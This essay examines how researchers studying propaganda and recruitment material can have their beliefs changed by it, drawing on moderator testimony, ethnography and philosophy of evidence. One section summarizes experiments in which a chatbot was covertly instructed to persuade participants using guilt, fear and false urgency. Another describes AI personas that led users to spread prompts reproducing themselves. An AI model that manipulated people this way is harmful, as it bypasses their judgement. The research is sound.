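# How to study persuasive or manipulative material when the study may change the researcher's mind

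## What makes persuasive material risky to study

Persuasive material is any text, film, speech or conversation meant to change what its audience believes, such as propaganda, recruitment leaflets and sales scripts. Historians, extremism researchers, intelligence analysts, content moderators and civil servants reporting on protest movements are among those who study it professionally. They may want to know who wrote it, how it works, or whether its claims are true. But the material can change researchers' minds too, and that change can affect their findings.

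To judge whether an argument's premises support its conclusion, a reader has to follow them, which means thinking the writer's thoughts in the order the writer chose. Most dangerous substances do not pose this problem, because a chemist can analyze a poison without swallowing any.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, a young man named Hippocrates wants to pay for lessons from Protagoras, a famous sophist (a travelling teacher of argument and public affairs). Socrates compares the sophist to a merchant who sells food for the soul. Merchants praise everything they sell, and some of them don't know which of it is wholesome. This matters little with real food, because the buyer can carry it home in a container and ask someone knowledgeable before eating any. But a buyer can't carry a teaching home without learning it, and by then it has already harmed or benefited the soul.

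In the translation on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, Socrates says the only safe customer is one with "a doctor's knowledge" of the soul. That is not much help to a researcher, since someone who already knew which doctrines were sound would have little need to investigate them. Socrates' own conduct is more useful. He goes to hear Protagoras anyway, but he wants the advice of older people and plans to consult other teachers as well. These precautions look sensible once the two men get inside the house, where strangers from several cities walk behind Protagoras, enchanted by his voice as if by Orpheus.

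The passage overstates the danger in one respect, because people can understand a claim without believing it. Most people see most advertisements without buying anything. Writing also lets a researcher keep a doctrine without taking it in, by locking a pamphlet in a cupboard or sending it to a colleague. But this changes only who takes the risk and when, because whoever reads the pamphlet must, like Hippocrates, take in the doctrine in order to examine it.

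### Three hazards and a quarrel over names

A persuasive hazard is material that tends to change the beliefs of those who study it, whether or not what it says is true. Suppose a skilfully edited film against a new dam would raise a typical viewer's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the dam will fail from 0.2 to 0.5, whether the dam was sound or cracked. The rise would then carry no information about the dam. The definition leaves open whether the change is harmful, because the viewer may end up nearer the truth if the dam is cracked.

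A memetic hazard is an idea that harms the people who take it in, often while prompting them to spread it. A small example is a chain letter that threatens a death in the family of anyone who fails to copy it. The threat frightens recipients, and they copy the letter because they are afraid.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. One of its first examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A virologist can read that sequence without changing their opinions, and the danger is that another reader might use it to make the pathogen.

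Bostrom deliberately limits the term "information hazard" to harm from true information, on the ground that much of the harm from false information is obvious. The term is therefore an awkward fit for propaganda, because whether a pamphlet's central claim counts as an information hazard depends on whether it is true, which may be what the researcher is trying to find out. But a false text can still create an information hazard for a reader who already trusts it. Bostrom gives the example of a man who takes a certain scripture literally and does not yet know that it commands him to drink sea water. It is true that the scripture contains this command, and learning so could kill him. Most researchers do not trust the text when they begin studying it, but one whom it converts may trust it by the end.

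Writers disagree about what to call information that harms the person who learns it. Many people call it an "infohazard". Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* treats limiting the word to this meaning as a misuse, because harm to the knower is only one subset of Bostrom's category, which covers risks of harm whether or not the harm occurs. Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, proposed calling the subset "cognitohazard", a word from the SCP Foundation, a body of collaborative horror fiction. By contrast, a later post, *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, would keep "infohazard" for things a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a half-read novel, and use "exfohazard" for things like the DNA sequence of smallpox, which does not damage the reader's own thinking. A commenter under that post who had once proposed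 "cognitohazard" concedes that it never caught on. People also disagree about "memetic hazard", which some use for anything that hurts the knower and others reserve for ideas that spread.

The definition matters because teams label folders with words like "infohazard." A colleague who learned Bostrom's sense will take the label to mean that the contents should not leave the building, while someone who learned the narrower sense will think that nobody should open the folder.

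### Persuasion, manipulation and falsehood

Persuasion is a broad term that includes giving people good reasons. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. This is adequate as a working definition, although philosophers have found manipulation hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most attempts to define it into three families, all of which face counterexamples.

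Definitions of manipulation fall into three families. The first defines it as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypass" means that the target doesn't deliberate at all, hardly anything outside hypnosis qualifies. If it means that the influence is hidden, the definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious to their targets. If it covers every influence that isn't strictly rational, graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation. The second family defines manipulation as trickery that induces a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. This describes what Iago does to Othello very well, but it fits peer pressure poorly. The third defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which leaves out misdirection because it involves no pressure. Some philosophers have concluded that no single definition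 will cover all the cases.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill, whose view the encyclopedia reports, suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. A coder on a research team can therefore record that a message shames the reader, or hides who sent it, without first deciding what manipulation is.

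Whether material is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is false. An honest engineer may argue carefully from a faulty gauge to a false conclusion, and a campaigner may shame people into believing something true. Manipulation doesn't require any false statements. A 90 per cent survival rate is the same fact as a 10 per cent death rate, yet some evidence suggests that more patients agree to an operation when the surgeon tells them the survival rate. People can also manipulate others by choosing which accurate information to include. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts it as manipulation to get someone to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The same can happen with belief, when a reader is led to a true conclusion by methods that would have convinced them just as easily if it were false.

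A researcher who shows that a text is manipulative has learned much more about the writer's methods than about whether the claims are true. The manipulation probably counts slightly against the claims, since liars may need it more than honest people do. But people with a real grievance and no access to the records also use guilt and fear, because those are the tools they have.

### Distress, drift and conversion

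The most familiar harm from studying such material is distress, such as the nightmares, disgust or low mood that can follow weeks of cruel or frightening content. Bostrom classes this as a psychological reaction hazard, in which information reduces well-being by causing sadness or a similar effect. Distress deserves serious attention from employers, but researchers can usually notice and report it, and they may still judge the evidence perfectly well while distressed.

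Drift is a small, often unnoticed shift of belief towards the material. Two of Bostrom's other categories describe how it might happen. A role model hazard is the risk that bad company corrupts us. He thinks this can happen through "social osmosis" even when we know the company is bad and would prefer to resist. A biasing hazard is the risk that information will trigger a bias we already have. His example is an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Those who saw a higher number tended to give a higher estimate, although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa and nobody was trying to persuade them of anything.

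Conversion means coming to believe the material's central claim or adopt its cause, as some content moderators came to believe what they moderated. Conversion is not always a mistake. A historian who studies a pamphlet about a massacre and becomes convinced that the massacre took place may have learned what happened.

Drift and conversion are harder to manage than distress or most workplace dangers because they affect the judgement needed to detect them. A chemist with a headache from solvent fumes still has enough judgement to work out that something is wrong. A researcher whose standards of evidence have shifted will use those same standards to check for damage, and will find none. Someone who has come round to a view also typically feels they have learned something. Facts that used to look unconnected now fit together, and colleagues who have not done the reading seem naive.

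Expertise does not reliably protect a researcher either. Bostrom points out that even knowing about human biases can lead unwary people further into error, because it gives them clever arguments for dismissing inconvenient facts. A propaganda specialist who is starting to be persuaded by a movement is well equipped to argue that it differs from the others they have studied.

In *The Paradox of Empathy*, the philosopher Paul (2021) argues that a commitment to truth requires people to be open to new evidence, even when it contradicts what they believe, yet some changes of mind might corrupt the mind that undergoes them. A researcher may expect that being converted would impair their judgment, but once converted may see their earlier self as ignorant. Both judgments come from a mind with a stake in the answer, and introspection can't supply an independent one. Whether a researcher may refuse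 to read something because of this risk is a hard question. Bostrom cautions against refusing too readily, because an excessive fear of contamination is stultifying and an extreme love of purity can produce intolerance.

### The plant case

In an invented example, a team of eight has to report on 400 recruitment messages from a movement that claims a regulator hid deaths at a chemical plant. The messages are manipulative. Some shame readers for having stayed silent, and others list the inspections that found faults but omit those that found none. But the claim might still be true, since regulators sometimes conceal things and people who discover a concealment sometimes write badly about it. Before anyone reads the messages, the team estimates a 0.10 probability that the claim is true.

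If 0.10 is about right, then one in ten accusations that look this likely at the outset is true. A team that nothing could persuade would be right about the other nine, but wrong about the one in which people had died and an official had covered it up. Being impossible to persuade is therefore the wrong goal.

Suppose that two of the eight finish the reading at 0.40. The figure alone doesn't show why. One of the messages may have quoted a genuine record that the team hadn't known about, in which case the other six should look at it and may have to change their estimates too. Or the two readers may have been swayed by spending three weeks reading angry, confident people. In either case, both will sincerely say that they followed the evidence.

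The team needs protection that does not depend on its members' confidence in their own judgement. There are four main kinds. Pre-commitment means setting rules, before anyone opens the first message, that limit what a reader may decide or do afterwards. Isolation limits who sees the material and how much each person sees. Blinding hides facts that could bias a reader or analyst, such as a message's source or the side it supports. In independent review, someone who has never seen the messages in their original form checks the work and, if necessary, the reader's change of mind.

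## How often the people who study such material are changed by it

How much protection a team needs depends on how often such material changes the people who study it, and nobody seems to have measured that. The available evidence consists of testimony from people who changed or who watched colleagues change, interviews with researchers about other kinds of harm, and experiments on paid volunteers. This evidence shows that the risk is real, but its size is very uncertain.

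### Moderators in Phoenix and researchers in Seattle

The best-known testimony is in *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), a journalist's report on a site in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 employees of the contractor Cognizant decided which posts broke Facebook's rules. A moderator might judge up to 400 posts a day and spend less than 30 seconds on each. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees, nearly all of whom appear under false names because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

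Two of them said their beliefs had changed. One had begun to question parts of the history of the Holocaust. The other, whom Newton calls Randy, spent about a year checking moderators' decisions. He saw so many videos claiming 9/11 was not a terrorist attack that he came to believe them. He also came to believe that several gunmen carried out the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, though the FBI found that one man did.

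The other accounts are second-hand. Interviewees described a colleague who believed the Earth was flat and tried to recruit others, and a man who casually used the word "Holohoax". After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, a moderator called Chloe watched horrified colleagues start to doubt that the students had been there, as more and more conspiracy posts came through the queue. Six moderators told Newton that conspiracy theories were often well received on the production floor.

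These accounts don't give a reliable rate. Two out of 12 interviewees is 17 per cent, which is probably much too high, because people who have had a bad time at work have more reason to talk to a reporter. Two out of 1,000 workers is 0.2 per cent, which is probably too low, because it leaves out everyone who changed their mind but never met Newton. There is also no record of what any of these people believed when they were hired, so the flat-Earther may already have held his theory. Facebook replied that the stories did not reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors. It also let Newton meet five volunteers, who said, with their boss sitting beside them, that they felt safe and supported.

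It is also hard to say how much of the change came from the posts themselves. Repetition may have caused some of it, a possibility researchers have tested on moderators in a controlled experiment. But the moderators could not discuss their work with friends or family, and they quickly grew close to one another. Some smoked marijuana during shifts. Randy's doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, and he now sleeps with a gun at his side. Someone that frightened may more readily believe in hidden attackers. A research team that talks openly and works reasonable hours would avoid some of these pressures.

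This happens in universities too. Owen (2019), writing for the journalism site Nieman Lab, compared Newton's findings with a talk Kate Starbird gave at Harvard the year before. Starbird directs a laboratory at the University of Washington and studies online conspiracy theories and disinformation. Members of her team had begun to believe some of the theories they were reading about, and were so confused about what was going on that they had trouble reporting their data. Her advice was to tie a rope around your ankle and have "someone to pull you back up".

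Starbird gave no numbers, and "beginning to believe" sounds more like a gradual shift than a full change of belief. But her account is better evidence than Newton's of how such material affects a research team. Her colleagues were academics who knew what they were reading and why, and a laboratory director has little to gain from telling an audience that her own team was affected.

### Ethnographers who joined in

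Ethnographers have been arguing about this problem for much longer, because they live among the people they study and take part in what they do. "Going native" is their old and rather condescending term for adopting that group's beliefs or way of life.

In *the ethnographic act*, Harding explains why a fieldworker among fundamental Baptists might start to have spiritual experiences like theirs. Fieldwork means spending a lot of time with them, doing what they do, listening as generously as possible and learning to talk in their terms. Harding points out that this is a compressed version of how the Baptists come to have such experiences. On this account, doing the fieldwork well creates the risk. A similar but weaker risk should apply to desk work, because a coder who reads a recruitment message sympathetically enough to explain its appeal is doing part of what a promising recruit does.

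In *When I Was a Swahili Woman*, Thompson (2019) revisits her fieldnotes and recordings to describe how she was lured into "becoming Swahili". She was married to a Zanzibari man for two years, during which she recorded conversations among Zanzibari women. She finds no clear distinction between conversion, going native and ordinary socialization. She also reveals things she had previously concealed, and argues that such revelations are valuable to the discipline.

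If researchers hide changes in their beliefs, published accounts undercount them. But fieldworkers whose beliefs don't change rarely write articles about it, so conversion looks more typical in the literature than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Some writers think the discipline worries too much about belief. In *Beyond Belief*, Howard (2013) argues that full immersion limits objectivity, while too much distance destroys any shared sense of reality with the people under study and repeats the habits of colonial scholarship. Howard proposes that researchers allow for the possibility of supernatural realities without committing themselves to any particular religion. The plant team similarly starts with a credence of 0.10 instead of zero. But a researcher who starts out open to a claim still needs a way to judge a later rise in credence.

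Pressure to convert can also push a researcher away. *Travailler sans affinité* ("Working without affinity") is an ethnologist's account, in French, of fieldwork begun in 1999 in a Pentecostal church in Burkina Faso. Church members persistently pressed the ethnologist to convert, and the ethnologist became more distant and sometimes irritated. This reaction can distort findings too, because an irritated researcher may miss whatever is true or attractive in a doctrine, and a team that checks only whether its researchers have converted will not notice the problem.

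Apparent conversion may also be a change in behaviour more than in belief. Balch (1980), in *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult*, took part in a UFO cult whose members seemed to change dramatically. Balch concluded that they had quickly learned new roles, and that their personalities, values and beliefs had changed much less than their behaviour suggested. The same may be true of the six moderators in Phoenix. Their colleagues competed to send each other the most offensive memes to lighten the mood, and one man, Li, caught himself talking the same way in a grocery store. An observer would struggle to tell a joke about a conspiracy theory from belief in one. Randy's case is harder to explain this way, since he was still planning escape routes from his house after leaving the job.

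Ethnographic cases probably overstate the risk of only reading the material. *Becoming believers* (2011) reports on a researcher who joined a new spiritualist group with five other newcomers and attended all its activities for eighteen months. It describes conversion as a many-sided process of changing thought, shaped partly by the group's structure and setting. An experienced advocate led the group. Someone reading leaflets in an office has no such leader and no fellow recruits. A researcher who joins a movement's chat channels or interviews its members for months is much closer to the ethnographer's position.

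### Interviews with extremism researchers

Extremism researchers do the work that most resembles the plant team's, and they have begun to study its effects on themselves. *Online Extremism and Terrorism Researchers' Security, Safety, and Resilience* (Pearson, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 39 researchers at universities, research institutes and think tanks in Europe and North America. Most of them studied far-right or violent jihadist activity online. Two-thirds reported some harm beyond that of any job, and more than half called it significant. Junior researchers reported the most harm. Nine of those interviewed had received death threats, some credible. Almost half had known nothing about the risks when they started.

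The headline findings are about distress, threats and missing support. They include no count of researchers whose beliefs moved towards the material, so a team can't estimate a conversion rate from them. Some of the third who reported no harm may still have changed their beliefs, since a convert probably wouldn't mention the change when asked about harm.

Distress is easier to measure, and employers have started to do so. When Newton visited, Facebook was testing a survey of moderators' "resiliency", their ability to recover from traumatic content and keep working. Owen noted that neither Facebook nor Cognizant appeared to be addressing the worry that the job was turning moderators into conspiracy theorists.

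There is some evidence that distress increases with exposure. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2014 study of journalists who handled images and video sent in by the public. The more often the journalists saw this material, the worse they tended to score on measures of anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and drinking. There is no similar result for belief, so for now a team has to guess whether the four-hundredth recruitment message is more dangerous than the fortieth.

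### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

An experiment can record people's beliefs before and after exposure and randomly assign what they see. Some recent experiments have used AI chatbots to try to persuade participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India recruited through crowd-working platforms.

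Participants first rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. The topics were a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, and one between two invented food supplements. About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model with a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one version, the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, everyone rated the topic again and could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

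On public policy and finance, the conversations generally changed more minds than the cards did. On health, the version of the model told to manipulate persuaded more people to switch sides than the cards did, but people who talked to the other version were less likely than card readers to become firmer in a view they already leaned towards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it duller, and that the health cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually convincing.

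These results are a limited guide to the size of the change. The effects are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. In an invented example, if 20 of 100 card readers switched sides, their odds of switching would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 of 100 chatbot users switched, their odds would be 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and the odds ratio would be about 1.7. Such a ratio shows that more people moved, but not how far they moved. And because the comparison group read one-sided cards, it doesn't show how much the cards themselves changed people's minds.

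The study's scoring would also miss the change in the plant case, because it counts a change in someone who starts out opposed to the side being argued only if they cross the midpoint of 50. The two readers who went from 0.10 to 0.40 are still below the midpoint, although they now think the claim four times as likely. The results also don't show how long a change lasts, because participants gave their second rating right after the conversation.

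More manipulative replies were not reliably more persuasive. On policy questions, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations that included appeals to guilt or fear, and more in those that included attacks on an out-group or attempts to make them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Still, the correlations are a reason not to assume that the crudest messages in a collection are the most persuasive.

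Information may be more persuasive than any of these tactics. Akbulut and colleagues summarize large 2025 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that the factual richness of a chatbot's replies mattered more than the model's size or how closely it tailored its case to the person. Lin and colleagues likewise found that chatbots swayed voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A researcher who hopes to notice manipulation by how it feels may therefore miss it, because someone persuaded by a selective list of true inspection reports will correctly remember being persuaded by facts.

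These results are hard to apply to professional readers, who differ from the participants in ways that could make them either harder or easier to persuade. Several differences suggest that professionals would change their minds less. Participants had no reason to hold firm views about funds and supplements that didn't exist. Those in the finance and health studies thought they were testing a new product, and those in the policy study could not leave the browser window to check anything. A professional knows that the material is propaganda, can look up its claims and may have years of training.

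But a participant had one short session with a single case, while a professional may spend weeks reading hundreds of messages promoting the same view. A professional also can't stop reading when the material becomes unpleasant, and has to understand it well enough to explain it to others. Small shifts in opinion that would fade after one session might add up. The experiments don't show which set of differences matters more.

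The policy and finance results are more useful for comparing formats. They suggest that talking to a persuasive chatbot is riskier than reading its transcripts.

### Reading and talking to AI personas

Lopez (2025) spent almost a month reading persuasive AI text for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. These chatbots had taken on lasting personas. Many encouraged their users to post manifestos about spirals and machine consciousness, along with prompts that would bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 in all. She worked by hand, without AI help, in case a model sabotaged or corrupted the record.

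Lopez does not say that the reading changed her, but the post records some changes of mind. At first she thought the talk of "The Spiral" was mystical nonsense meant to manipulate users. She later decided that the personas really seemed to care about it, because they discussed it so much among themselves. In a comment that appears to be hers, she writes that she is "increasingly convinced" that words like "trying" and "hopes" apply to them. She also began archiving the texts that define individual personas and offered to store any that users sent in.

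Calling this drift on the evidence of the post alone would be unfair. She gives reasons, and says her existing view of how language models work had led her to expect something like it. She also moved the other way when a commenter questioned her claim that most of the cases were clearly harmful, agreeing that she had probably overstated it and editing the post. But there is no dated record of what she believed beforehand, so an outsider cannot tell how far the reading moved her.

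A clearer case appears in the comments, from someone who had heard about people drawing out these personas and wanted to study it. The commenter began passing transcripts between several models and "fell completely into the altered mental state". The state lasted from April to about late June, while the commenter was sleeping too little, and led to grandiose beliefs and several blog posts about an impossible theory of physics. By the time of writing, the commenter claimed they could enter and leave the state at will. Another commenter replied that calling one's mental state unlike anything the world has seen is typical of mania, and pointed to a list of symptoms. The first commenter recognized more symptoms from the list, including a spree of buying books on the occult, and partly agreed.

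The story is anonymous, and nobody in the discussion was in a position to diagnose anyone. It does fit the experiments, since Lopez read other people's conversations and the commenter had their own. But two people can't establish a pattern, and readers differ a great deal. A third commenter found the personas' writing so boring that it took effort to get through the samples in the post.

### What one team can estimate

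A team of eight could use the two Phoenix figures to estimate the chance that at least one member converts. If each reader has a chance *p* of converting, and the readers don't influence one another, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is about 1.6 per cent when *p* is 0.2 per cent and about 77 per cent when *p* is 17 per cent. This range is too wide to be much use. Readers also do influence one another, as the flat-Earther in Phoenix was trying to do, so several conversions in one team may be more likely than the formula implies.

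A small team's clean record does not rule out a serious risk. Suppose that eight people have read similar material and none of them changed. If each had a 31 per cent chance of being changed, all eight would still be unaffected about one time in twenty.

With so little evidence available, a team leader who asks the readers how easily they could be swayed will probably get answers that are too reassuring. People tend to believe that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves, a pattern that the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. At least some of this confidence must be mistaken, since no more than half of a group can be harder to sway than its median member.

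Li complained that the counsellors in Phoenix expected moderators to notice for themselves when they were in trouble, although most of those who were deteriorating "don't even see it". He was talking about mental health, but the same is true of drifting beliefs. Lopez found that some of the people drawn in by AI personas had once sneered at AI enthusiasts.

Some people who think they are hard to persuade are right, of course. But the ones who are wrong will give the same answer.

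## Deciding whether to read the material, and who should

A team that can't be sure it would resist the material can avoid the risk by not reading it, and sometimes it loses very little by doing so. If the only question is whether people died at the chemical plant, the best evidence is probably in death certificates, hospital files and inspection records, which nobody wrote to recruit anyone. If the question is how the movement wins people over, somebody has to read the messages, though 40 of them may be enough. The team should start by listing what it wants to find out and marking the questions it can answer only from the originals.

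Some philosophers have made a bolder argument for not reading the material, which is that someone who already knows a claim is false may have nothing to learn from the case for it.

### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke presented this argument as a paradox to an audience in Cambridge in 1972. Suppose a woman knows that her car is in the car park. If it is there, any evidence that it is somewhere else is misleading, meaning that it points to a false conclusion. She can work this out, so she knows that all such evidence is misleading. Above all, she wants to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one, and accepting misleading evidence would lead to one or the other. She should therefore resolve now to ignore any evidence that her car has gone. She then ignores both a reliable colleague who reports seeing a car just like hers on a tow truck and a phone call from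 the towing company.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion is absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, most specialists accepted Gilbert Harman's 1973 reply that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before the colleague speaks, the woman knows that any such report would be misleading. Once he has spoken, she may no longer know where her car is. If so, she also no longer knows that his report is misleading, and she isn't justified in ignoring it.

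Kripke later objected that he had been talking about a resolution made in advance. Harman's reply explains why the woman must listen once her colleague has spoken, but not why she shouldn't avoid him all morning. In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) asks why we shouldn't return the book unopened, or take a pill that prevents any change of mind. A research team is in the same position, because it decides before anyone opens the first message.

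Salow's answer is to ask what a person should believe supposing the evidence turns out to be strong. Someone picks up a suitcase, judges that it weighs about 15 kg, and reasonably believes that it weighs less than 18 kg. Supposing it weighs more than 17.5 kg, their estimate was far off, and they should no longer assume that it weighs less than 18 kg. A dogmatist would advise them not to check whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg, because the answer could only make them lose a true belief, but they have no reason to protect the belief in the one case where checking would threaten it. The plant team likewise thinks the movement's claim is probably false, but it would not think so supposing the messages contain a genuine record of a death.

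There is also a mathematical argument against avoiding evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence maximizes expected value if it takes negligible time, effort and money. Roughly, the evidence either leaves a person's decision unchanged or changes it to one that looks better given the added information. This assumes that people handle the evidence properly once they have it. Salow makes the same assumption, and adds that avoiding evidence needn't be dogmatic when the assumption fails. It may well fail when the material is dangerously persuasive. A team can therefore have a good reason not to read something without knowing that it is false, but it has to weigh the benefits of reading against the drawbacks in each case.

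### Fantl's argument for a closed mind

Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), accepts much of the dogmatist's conclusion. On his definition, a person is open-minded towards an argument if they meet three conditions. Feelings such as fear or prejudice don't dispose them against being persuaded. They aren't disposed to break the ordinary rules of inquiry unreasonably, for instance by reading only one side. And they are willing to become significantly less confident in their own view if, after spending real time on the argument, they find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Someone who isn't willing to lose confidence in this way is closed-minded towards the argument, even if they read every word of it.

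Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" when a reader has studied it, finds each step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about what is wrong. Such an argument may still be bad. For example, a trick proof that 1 equals 0 is apparently flawless to anyone who misses the division by zero.

His case has three premises:

1. There are important, ordinary situations in which a person knows that a counterargument is misleading, even if they have studied it and found it apparently flawless.
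2. A person who knows, in an ordinary situation, that a counterargument is misleading shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly.
3. In some of these situations, the person shouldn't engage with it closed-mindedly either.

It follows that people sometimes shouldn't engage with an argument at all, even when they have the time and the qualifications.

In some cases, it is easy to accept that people can know something even when they can't answer an argument against it. Few people can say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but nobody stops believing in motion. Fantl extends the point to controversial subjects such as evolution and the Holocaust. Clever people work hard to defend the wrong side of such disputes, so ordinary readers should expect to meet arguments they can't fault, even when they are right. Failing to find the flaw is therefore only weak evidence that they are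 wrong.

Fantl's X-ray example shows that some unanswered evidence does destroy knowledge. A surgeon tells you that a bone in your wrist is broken. You then see your X-ray on another doctor's desk, with a note saying "No visible fracture". You can't read X-rays, but you no longer know that the bone is broken, because a clear X-ray would be surprising if it were. Persuasive arguments about a public controversy are not surprising in the same way. By this reasoning, the plant team learns almost nothing from the mere existence of 400 persuasive messages, since a movement would produce them whether or not its claim was true. A genuine inspection record listing deaths would be much more like the X-ray.

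Fantl argues from knowledge to closed-mindedness using a principle about action: if you know something that is a decisive reason to act, you should act on it. If you know that a glass contains petrol, for example, you should refuse to drink it. Similarly, if you know that an argument is misleading, you normally have a decisive reason not to let it lower your confidence. Fantl answers the objection that checking is safer by imagining a shipowner who says that his ship is seaworthy and that he had better find out whether it is. Fantl considers this incoherent, because an owner who feels the need to check is no longer treating the ship's condition as something he knows.

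The obvious worry is that people who are wrong will apply the same principle. A person who denies global warming will think they know that the climate scientists' arguments are misleading. Fantl answers that people can misapply any rule with an "if" in it. "If the gun is loaded, don't shoot" is still correct, even though people are sometimes mistaken about whether a gun is loaded.

This defends the truth of the rule but doesn't make the rule usable. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) describes a gravely ill woman who has in front of her a cup of medicine that would cure her. In one sense she should drink it, but she can't act on that because she doesn't know what is in the cup. Someone who knows that a claim is false may be in a similar position if they can't tell their knowledge from a confident mistake. Biro (2022), in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, makes the related point that people's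 attitude to evidence depends on what they think they know, not on what they know. The movement's members think they know that the regulator hid deaths, so they would apply Fantl's rule to the regulator's reply.

A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises another objection. Fantl accepts that if large numbers of respected historians testified that George Washington was not the first American president, anyone who heard them would stop knowing that he was. But by Fantl's own rule, the reviewer argues, a person who knew the testimony was coming should have refused to listen. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology". The objection repeats Kripke's point about advance resolutions, and Fantl largely accepts the consequence. He holds that people should be unwilling to lower their confidence before they meet such evidence, but should lower it afterwards if the evidence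 has destroyed their knowledge.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has questioned the definition of open-mindedness. He suggests that being open-minded may just mean being willing to keep thinking about an argument, without deciding beforehand what would change your mind. Fantl replied in 2024 that a scholar could spend a lifetime thinking about Zeno's arguments with no intention of ever doubting that things move, and that nobody would call this scholar open-minded about motion. Much research on propaganda fits this example. A historian of Holocaust denial can read its literature for decades, with great curiosity about how it works, and never treat whether the Holocaust happened as an open question.

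### Engaging without being open to persuasion

Fantl thinks that even closed-minded engagement is often wrong, mainly because of what it does to the other person. Hiding a closed mind deceives them, while announcing it usually offends them and changes nothing. Public debate can also lend credibility to a view that doesn't deserve it.

McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. She imagines a good friend who loses their job, spends months at home on social media and starts repeating parts of the QAnon conspiracy theory. She would try to understand how the friend came to believe it, without treating the theory as something that might be true. In her view this need not be deceptive, because leaving something unsaid is different from lying, and the friend might well share the goal of regaining their autonomy. It also reduces the risk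 that she will lose knowledge, because she focuses more on her friend than on the theory.

Fantl concedes that this can be done, but he thinks few people have the charm for it. The friend believes they have discovered something important and wants an answer to each of their points, not counselling.

This dispute hardly affects someone reading leaflets in an office, who has nobody to deceive or insult. It matters much more to a researcher who interviews the movement's members or joins their chat channels. That researcher has to choose between being candid, which may end the conversation, and pretending to be open-minded, which is a kind of deception and also requires them to spend months acting like someone who might be convinced.

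### When the answer is still unknown

All of Fantl's conclusions depend on the reader already knowing that the material's claim is false. The plant team doesn't know this, since it gives a credence of 0.10 to the claim that a regulator hid deaths. The team can't infer that the movement's arguments are misleading, so Fantl gives it no reason to ignore them. If the team did know the answer, there would be little point in asking it to investigate.

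A team studying Holocaust denial doesn't need a reader who is prepared to be convinced, because it already knows that the central claim is false. The material may still harm or change the people who read it, so the team has to consider those risks.

Most collections contain both uncertain claims and claims the team can safely dismiss. The plant messages might include the uncertain claim that the regulator hid deaths, along with the claim that a secret society controls the weather. The team can separate the two sorts before it assigns any reading. At least one person who assesses the uncertain claims must be willing to change their mind, or the team has settled the question without investigating it.

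### Novices and experts

Fantl gives an argument for choosing an amateur rather than an expert to read the material. A person who knows no statistics should expect to be taken in by a misleading statistical argument, so they learn very little when a statistical argument seems flawless to them. They can keep their existing knowledge, provided it rests on evidence they are competent to judge.

Some invented numbers show how this works. One of the plant messages argues from statistics that too many people near the plant have died. Suppose that a novice would find no flaw in 80 per cent of such arguments when the conclusion is true, and in 60 per cent when it is false. If the novice starts from a credence of 0.10 and finds no flaw, Bayes' theorem gives a new credence of

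(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13.

An epidemiologist would also find no flaw in 80 per cent of the arguments with true conclusions, but would be fooled by only 5 per cent of the others. If the epidemiologist finds no flaw, the new credence is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

Neither reader found a flaw, but the novice's belief in the claim should barely change, while the epidemiologist should now think the claim more likely true than not. For the same reason, the novice's reaction is almost useless to a team that wants to know whether the claim is true.

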